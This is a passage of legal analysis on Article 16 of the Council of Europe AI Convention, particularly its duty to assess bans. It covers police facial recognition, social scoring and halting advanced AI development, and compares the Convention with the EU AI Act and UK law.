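Paragraph 4 arguably makes no practical difference. States could ban uses of AI before the Convention existed, and Article 22 confirms that they still can. The duty begins only when a government has already concluded that a use is incompatible with basic values, and such a government would probably think about stopping it anyway. A government that doesn't want to act can avoid the duty by not reaching that conclusion, because no body under the Convention can overrule its judgement.

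One reply is that paragraph 4 forces governments to confront the question, which has some merit where a government has not made up its mind or does not know what its agencies are doing. A Party also includes its courts, so if a country's highest court ruled that a police system violated human rights, the government could hardly claim that the state did not consider that use incompatible with them. The national oversight body could then ask for the assessment, and other Parties could raise the matter when they discussed the state's report. But the government might answer in one sentence that it had considered a ban and preferred new guidelines, and paragraph 4 would give nobody grounds to demand more.

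Supporters can also argue that the paragraph makes bans more legitimate by treating them as a normal option in a treaty that countries as different as Japan and Ukraine have signed. The Italian news agency ANSA (2024) reported in February 2024 that the CAI's chair, Thomas Schneider, wanted the treaty to send a "clear signal" in favour of a global ban on AI practices that undermine democracy, from the amplification of disinformation to mass surveillance. A minister could cite paragraph 4 in response to complaints that a ban would harm innovation, although opponents could cite the commentary, which reserves bans for unacceptable risks. The argument is plausible, but it can't be tested against practice while the Convention is not in force.

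The third reply, that existing human rights law limits what a state may find compatible, is correct. Article 21 preserves existing rights, and a government cannot make a violation lawful by declaring that it sees no problem. The European Court of Human Rights can rule against any member state of the Council of Europe, whatever that state has concluded under paragraph 4. But the Court could do the same if paragraph 4 did not exist, so anyone who makes this reply concedes much of the original argument. The drafters did not intend the Convention to create new human rights obligations. The protection is also uneven, since Canada and Japan are outside the Court's jurisdiction and are subject only to weaker international supervision.

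Paragraph 4 seems to add a modest procedural duty. Its effect will depend on whether courts, parliaments and oversight bodies use it to demand answers.

Ian Andrew Barber, legal expert at Global Partners Digital, also warned in CircleID's *The World's First Treaty on AI* that a duty to assess, without common criteria, could lead to different bans in different countries. EU members have to ban social scoring under the AI Act, for example, but other Parties might not ban it. The warning is sound, although the Convention leaves these differences in place rather than creating them. An ambitious common list of bans would have helped, but a list that every negotiating state could accept might have been very short.

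### Live facial recognition by police

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist while they are still nearby. When police use it, the Convention applies in full, unless national security is at stake. The June 2022 draft would have banned it. Under the final text, three governments could reach three different results:

- The first considers live recognition compatible with human rights if police search only for suspects in serious crimes and immediately delete everyone else's data. It has no duty under paragraph 4, but it must still manage the risks under paragraphs 1 to 3.
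- The second objects only to scanning at demonstrations, because people may stay away for fear that police will identify them. It must assess whether that use needs a ban, and it can leave cameras at railway stations alone.
- The third considers all live scanning incompatible until there is a law to control it. It imposes a two-year moratorium and will then review the error rates and the new safeguards.

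All three would comply with paragraph 4, but human rights law gives the first government less freedom than the paragraph does. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated a peaceful protester's rights to privacy and free expression after police used facial recognition to identify him. The Court did not rule out every police use of the technology, so a member state could still defend narrow uses, but it would struggle to defend scanning peaceful demonstrations.

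### Social scoring

Social scoring means rating people on their behaviour or personal characteristics and treating them better or worse as a result. Most governments that have signed the Convention would probably condemn a system that denied someone housing because of their friends' political opinions, but they would find it harder to agree on where social scoring begins.

The city that scores welfare claimants for fraud risk might use only benefit records and have an investigator check every flag. It would then be judging people on information from the same context, for a purpose connected to that information. If it added unpaid parking fines and social media posts, and let a high score stop payments, the system would resemble the social scoring in the June 2022 list, because data from one part of life would determine access to an essential service in another. Under the final text, each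 Party decides where to draw this line, although the AI Act already sets one for EU members.

The change also affects companies. The June 2022 ban on social scoring covered private users as well as public authorities. Norway has chosen to apply Chapters II to VI of the final text to private actors. Once bound by the treaty, it would therefore have to apply paragraph 4 if landlords shared a score for prospective tenants. Ukraine could address the risk from such a score by other means.

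### A halt to developing advanced systems

Suppose a government fears that a class of highly capable AI systems could escape human control. Paragraph 4 probably does not oblige it to consider stopping companies from developing them, even if it believes that the systems would threaten human rights.

The word "uses" is the main obstacle to applying this duty to design and development. Elsewhere the Convention refers more broadly to "activities within the lifecycle", which include both. Article 18 of the Council of Europe's June 2022 draft required efficient procedures for imposing a moratorium or ban on the "design, development and application" of a system. The research exemption also supports the narrower reading, because under it the treaty generally does not apply to systems that are not yet available for use.

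A government could make two arguments that paragraph 4 covers such a halt. The first is that stopping development can be an "other appropriate measure" in respect of a use. This argument is strongest for a system with only one plausible purpose. If a company were building a tool solely to manipulate voters, stopping the project would be an obvious way to prevent that use. The argument is much weaker for general-purpose systems, which people can use for medical research as well as fraud.

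The second argument is that some development involves use. A company might test an unfinished system on the public, in which case the research exemption may not apply, or use it internally before releasing it. A state could consider these uses incompatible and assess whether to ban them, but the company could still keep training the system under such a ban.

The state can still order a halt under its own law, but it would be acting on its own initiative. Paragraph 4 would also have little effect on American developers unless the United States ratified the treaty, which GPPi (2026) considers highly unlikely under the Trump administration.

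## How the EU AI Act compares

Article 16 requires states to achieve a result but lets them choose how. The EU's AI Act is a regulation, so it binds companies and public authorities in all 27 member states without national laws to implement it.

Under Article 16, the city that scores welfare claimants for fraud risk and its supplier have only the duties their state decides to impose. The AI Act imposes duties on each of them directly. It treats the supplier as a "provider", which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the city as a "deployer", which uses the system in its work.

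The Act also provides for fines. The maximum for a banned practice is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower). A company with a turnover of €1 billion therefore risks a fine of up to €70 million. The maximum for breaching most other duties is €15 million or 3%. Each member state decides to what extent regulators may fine its public bodies, so the city may risk much less than its supplier. The Convention, which is strictest with public authorities, provides for no fines.

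| Subject | Article 16 | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | States and the EU | Mainly providers and deployers |
| Bans | No list; each Party assesses the need for bans on uses it considers incompatible | Article 5 bans ten practices, some with exceptions |
| Review of bans | No timetable | Once a year |
| Risk management | Measures covering all AI systems within the treaty's scope, graduated by risk | Article 9, for providers of high-risk systems |
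| Impact assessment | The Party decides who carries it out | Article 27, for public bodies and certain companies |
| What is at stake | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Health, safety and fundamental rights |
| General-purpose models | No separate tier | Extra duties for models with systemic risk |

### Banned practices

Article 5 originally banned eight practices:

- manipulating or deceiving people in ways that cause significant harm, or are likely to
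- exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation, with the same effect
- social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment, or to worse treatment in a context unrelated to the data
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits
- building facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
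- using biometric data to infer characteristics such as race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation
- live biometric identification by police in public places, with exceptions

The Act's social scoring ban closely resembles the one in the Convention's June 2022 draft. The city would risk breaking the Act's ban if it considered parking fines and social media posts when deciding whether to stop payments. The Act is more permissive than the draft on live facial recognition. Police may use it to look for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes. They need a national law that permits it and, except in emergencies, prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority.

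The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, extended the list of bans to cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the new rules if it designs a system for this purpose, or if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. A user breaks them only by setting out to make the material.

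These bans took effect on 2 December 2026. National authorities and the AI Office, part of the European Commission, will enforce them. The Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* says that individuals can complain to the authorities or go directly to court. Article 16 does not give individuals either option.

Authorities still have to use judgement with the AI Act's fixed list of bans, because they have to apply Article 5 case by case, as Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices*. A year after the original bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any action under them.

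### Risk management and impact assessment

The Act's duties on risk mostly concern "high-risk" systems. These include safety components of products such as lifts and medical devices, and systems for sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring, policing, asylum and access to public benefits. Annex III covers the city's system if officials use its scores to reduce, stop or reclaim benefits. If a score only prompted a phone call, the supplier might argue that the system was not high-risk.

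Article 9 of the Act requires the supplier to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The supplier must identify known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until it can judge the remaining risk acceptable. It must test the system before sale against measures set in advance, and take account of what it learns once customers are using the system. These duties are similar to Article 16(2) of the Convention, but they do not depend on what a government considers appropriate.

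Article 27 adds an assessment by the user. It covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. According to the text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, the city would have to describe:

- how it will use the system, for how long and how often
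- which groups the system is likely to affect, and what harm they could suffer
- how staff will oversee the system
- what the city will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

Under Article 27, the city must complete the impact assessment before first use, update it when something changes and send the results to the supervisory authority. Article 16 requires documentation but not its submission. It does require a state's measures to consider claimants' perspectives where appropriate, whereas Article 27 does not oblige the city to consult claimants or specify how much risk is too much.

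The omnibus made the assessment easier to complete. The city may now copy or cross-reference relevant parts of any data protection assessment it already has to carry out under the GDPR, the EU's privacy law.

### General-purpose models

The Convention has no separate rules for general-purpose models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. The AI Act has rules for all of them and stricter ones for those with "systemic risk", meaning their capabilities or reach could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

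Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This power comes closer to a halt on advanced AI than anything in Article 16 of the Convention, although the Act does not expressly allow the Commission to forbid training a model.

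Article 16 covers the same model through the systems built on it. A state would have to address the risks when a hospital or ministry used one, but it would not need a special regime for the model's developer.

### Where the Convention reaches further

The assessments required by Articles 9 and 27 of the Act cover harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, but neither clearly treats damage to an institution as a harm in itself. The Act does mention democracy and the rule of law in its opening article, and its high-risk list includes systems for influencing elections and assisting judges.

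Suppose a justice ministry gives judges a tool that drafts rulings, and the judges begin to accept almost every draft. Each ruling might be defensible, so an assessment of harm to individuals could find little wrong. Under Article 16, the judges' loss of independent judgement is still an impact on the rule of law, and the state must have measures to identify it.

Article 16 also covers systems outside the AI Act's high-risk classes. If the city used a chatbot only to answer general questions about benefits, the AI Act would require little more than telling people they were talking to a machine. But if the chatbot wrongly told claimants that they did not qualify, some would never apply. A Party to the Convention needs some way to detect and monitor this kind of harm, though lighter measures may be enough.

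The EU could reply that the Explanatory Report lets states limit operational assessments to chosen categories, and that its high-risk classes are those categories. This would justify not requiring the city to assess its chatbot, but not the absence of any relevant measures. Other EU laws fill part of the gap. The GDPR applies when the chatbot handles personal data, and the Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess risks to elections and public debate.

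### What applies now

The omnibus also postponed the duties that most resemble Article 16. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and it came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the rules on high-risk systems were due to apply. The European Parliament and Council justified the delay by pointing out that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Duties under the AI Act | Original date | Current date |
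|---|---|---|
| Original eight bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Two new bans | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems listed in Annex III, including Articles 9 and 27 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Older systems have even longer to comply. If the supplier puts the fraud-scoring system on the market before 2 December 2027 and does not significantly change its design, the supplier and the city have until 2 August 2030. An equivalent system for a private company could remain exempt indefinitely.

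If the Convention entered into force in April 2027, Article 16 would bind the EU for eight months before Article 9 of the AI Act applied to any system. The EU could argue that it had already "adopted" the required measures, but rules that do not yet apply cannot identify or reduce risks. In the meantime, it would have to rely on the GDPR and other existing laws, which do not clearly cover all seven features in Article 16(2), most obviously testing before first use.

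### How the EU carries out the Convention

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) argued that the Convention and the AI Act overlapped so much that only the EU had the power to join. It proposed that the EU become a Party without its member states and implement the Convention "exclusively" through the AI Act and other relevant EU law. The European Parliament consented in March 2026, and the EU ratified the Convention on 15 May.

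The arrangement makes it harder for the Convention to enter into force, which requires ratification by three Council of Europe members. Because the 27 EU countries are not ratifying it themselves, only 19 members can meet that requirement, and 15 of those have signed.

It also affects voting in the Conference of the Parties. The European Commission wants the EU to have 27 votes, one for each member state. If other Parties refuse, the Commission plans to propose letting EU countries join alongside the EU. The dispute could arise early, because the Conference must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus within a year of the Convention's entry into force.

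The EU's declaration on private actors, reproduced in the Dutch government's treaty database, covers companies "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the EU, but does not mention design or development. A company that built a surveillance system in the EU solely for a foreign police force would probably fall outside both the declaration and the Act.

Once in force, the Convention will rank above ordinary EU legislation. If a future omnibus repealed Article 9 of the AI Act without replacing it, the EU could be in breach of Article 16 of the Convention. But EU courts generally strike down legislation for violating a treaty only if the treaty's terms are precise and unconditional, and much of Article 16 is neither. Judges are more likely to use it to interpret unclear parts of the AI Act.

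### Does the EU's list satisfy paragraph 4?

Paragraph 4 requires an assessment rather than a list of bans, so the AI Act's procedure for reviewing its bans is the best evidence of compliance. Article 112 requires the Commission to "assess the need for amendment" of the Article 5 list once a year and send its findings to the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national governments are represented. This wording closely matches the Convention's, but the Convention sets no interval and does not require a Party to report the result to its parliament.

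The Commission can propose an amendment to the list, but Parliament and the Council must adopt it. The list grew with the 2026 bans. The preamble to the omnibus refers to the annual review and gives the widespread use of AI to make abusive images as a reason for acting.

The review may overlook threats to institutions. Article 112's list of what the Commission should consider when proposing amendments includes technological developments, health, safety and fundamental rights, but not democracy or the rule of law. The Commission could therefore complete its review without asking whether a particular use undermines elections. If the EU already considered that use incompatible with democracy, paragraph 4 of the Convention's Article 16 would require it to assess the need for a moratorium, ban or other measures.

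It is also unclear whose opinion counts. Suppose an EU country's highest court rules that the police violate human rights by using AI to forecast crime. If the country were a Party, the ruling would arguably count as the country's view. But only the EU is a Party, and it could say that its institutions had not reached that conclusion. The country would still have to obey the ruling, but paragraph 4 would not clearly require anyone to consider a wider ban.

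Despite these gaps, the EU probably satisfies paragraph 4. It has examined and banned practices it considers contrary to its values, and its annual review is more demanding than anything in the Convention.

### What is left to the member states

EU countries have the most freedom over live facial recognition. Each can let its police use all, some or none of the exceptions in Article 5 of the AI Act. A country that forbids all such use therefore goes further than the Act without conflicting with it.

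They may also be able to demand more thorough impact assessments. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets a minimum, so national authorities can examine a system more rigorously before using it. By contrast, the Act fully harmonises providers' duties so that companies can sell the same system throughout the EU.

For the same reason, a member state has little freedom to ban products. A ban on selling emotion recognition systems to shops, for example, would probably conflict with the AI Act, which does not ban them. Article 22 of the Convention would not help, since it does not override the division of powers within the EU. The government could still decide not to buy such a system for its own offices.

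National security remains the responsibility of EU member states, and both the Convention and the AI Act largely exclude it. The European Commission proposed that its representatives not discuss the subject in the Conference of the Parties. The EU is therefore unlikely to raise a national intelligence service's use of AI there.

### A signatory without a list: the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has no general law equivalent to the AI Act and no statutory list of banned AI practices like the one in the Act's Article 5. In its 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the government set out five principles, including safety, fairness and accountability, and asked existing regulators to apply them in their own fields. It chose not to make the principles statutory at first, arguing that new legal duties could hold back innovation.

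British law can still stop a particular use. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled that a police force had used live facial recognition unlawfully. The rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras. The force had also not properly assessed the effects on privacy or done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court did not ban the technology, and police later resumed using it under revised rules.

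If the Convention had bound the UK at the time, this outcome could have satisfied paragraph 4. The government could have treated the judgment as a finding of incompatibility, considered a ban and chosen tighter rules as an "other appropriate measure", all without needing a list of banned practices.

Paragraphs 1 to 3 could be harder for the UK to satisfy. The white paper's principles help, even though they are non-binding. But a British city with a fraud-scoring system would also need to repeat its assessments, monitor for harm and keep records, and the state would have to show which of its measures covered each task. Data protection law covers much of this when a system processes personal data, but less when the harm is to democracy or the rule of law.
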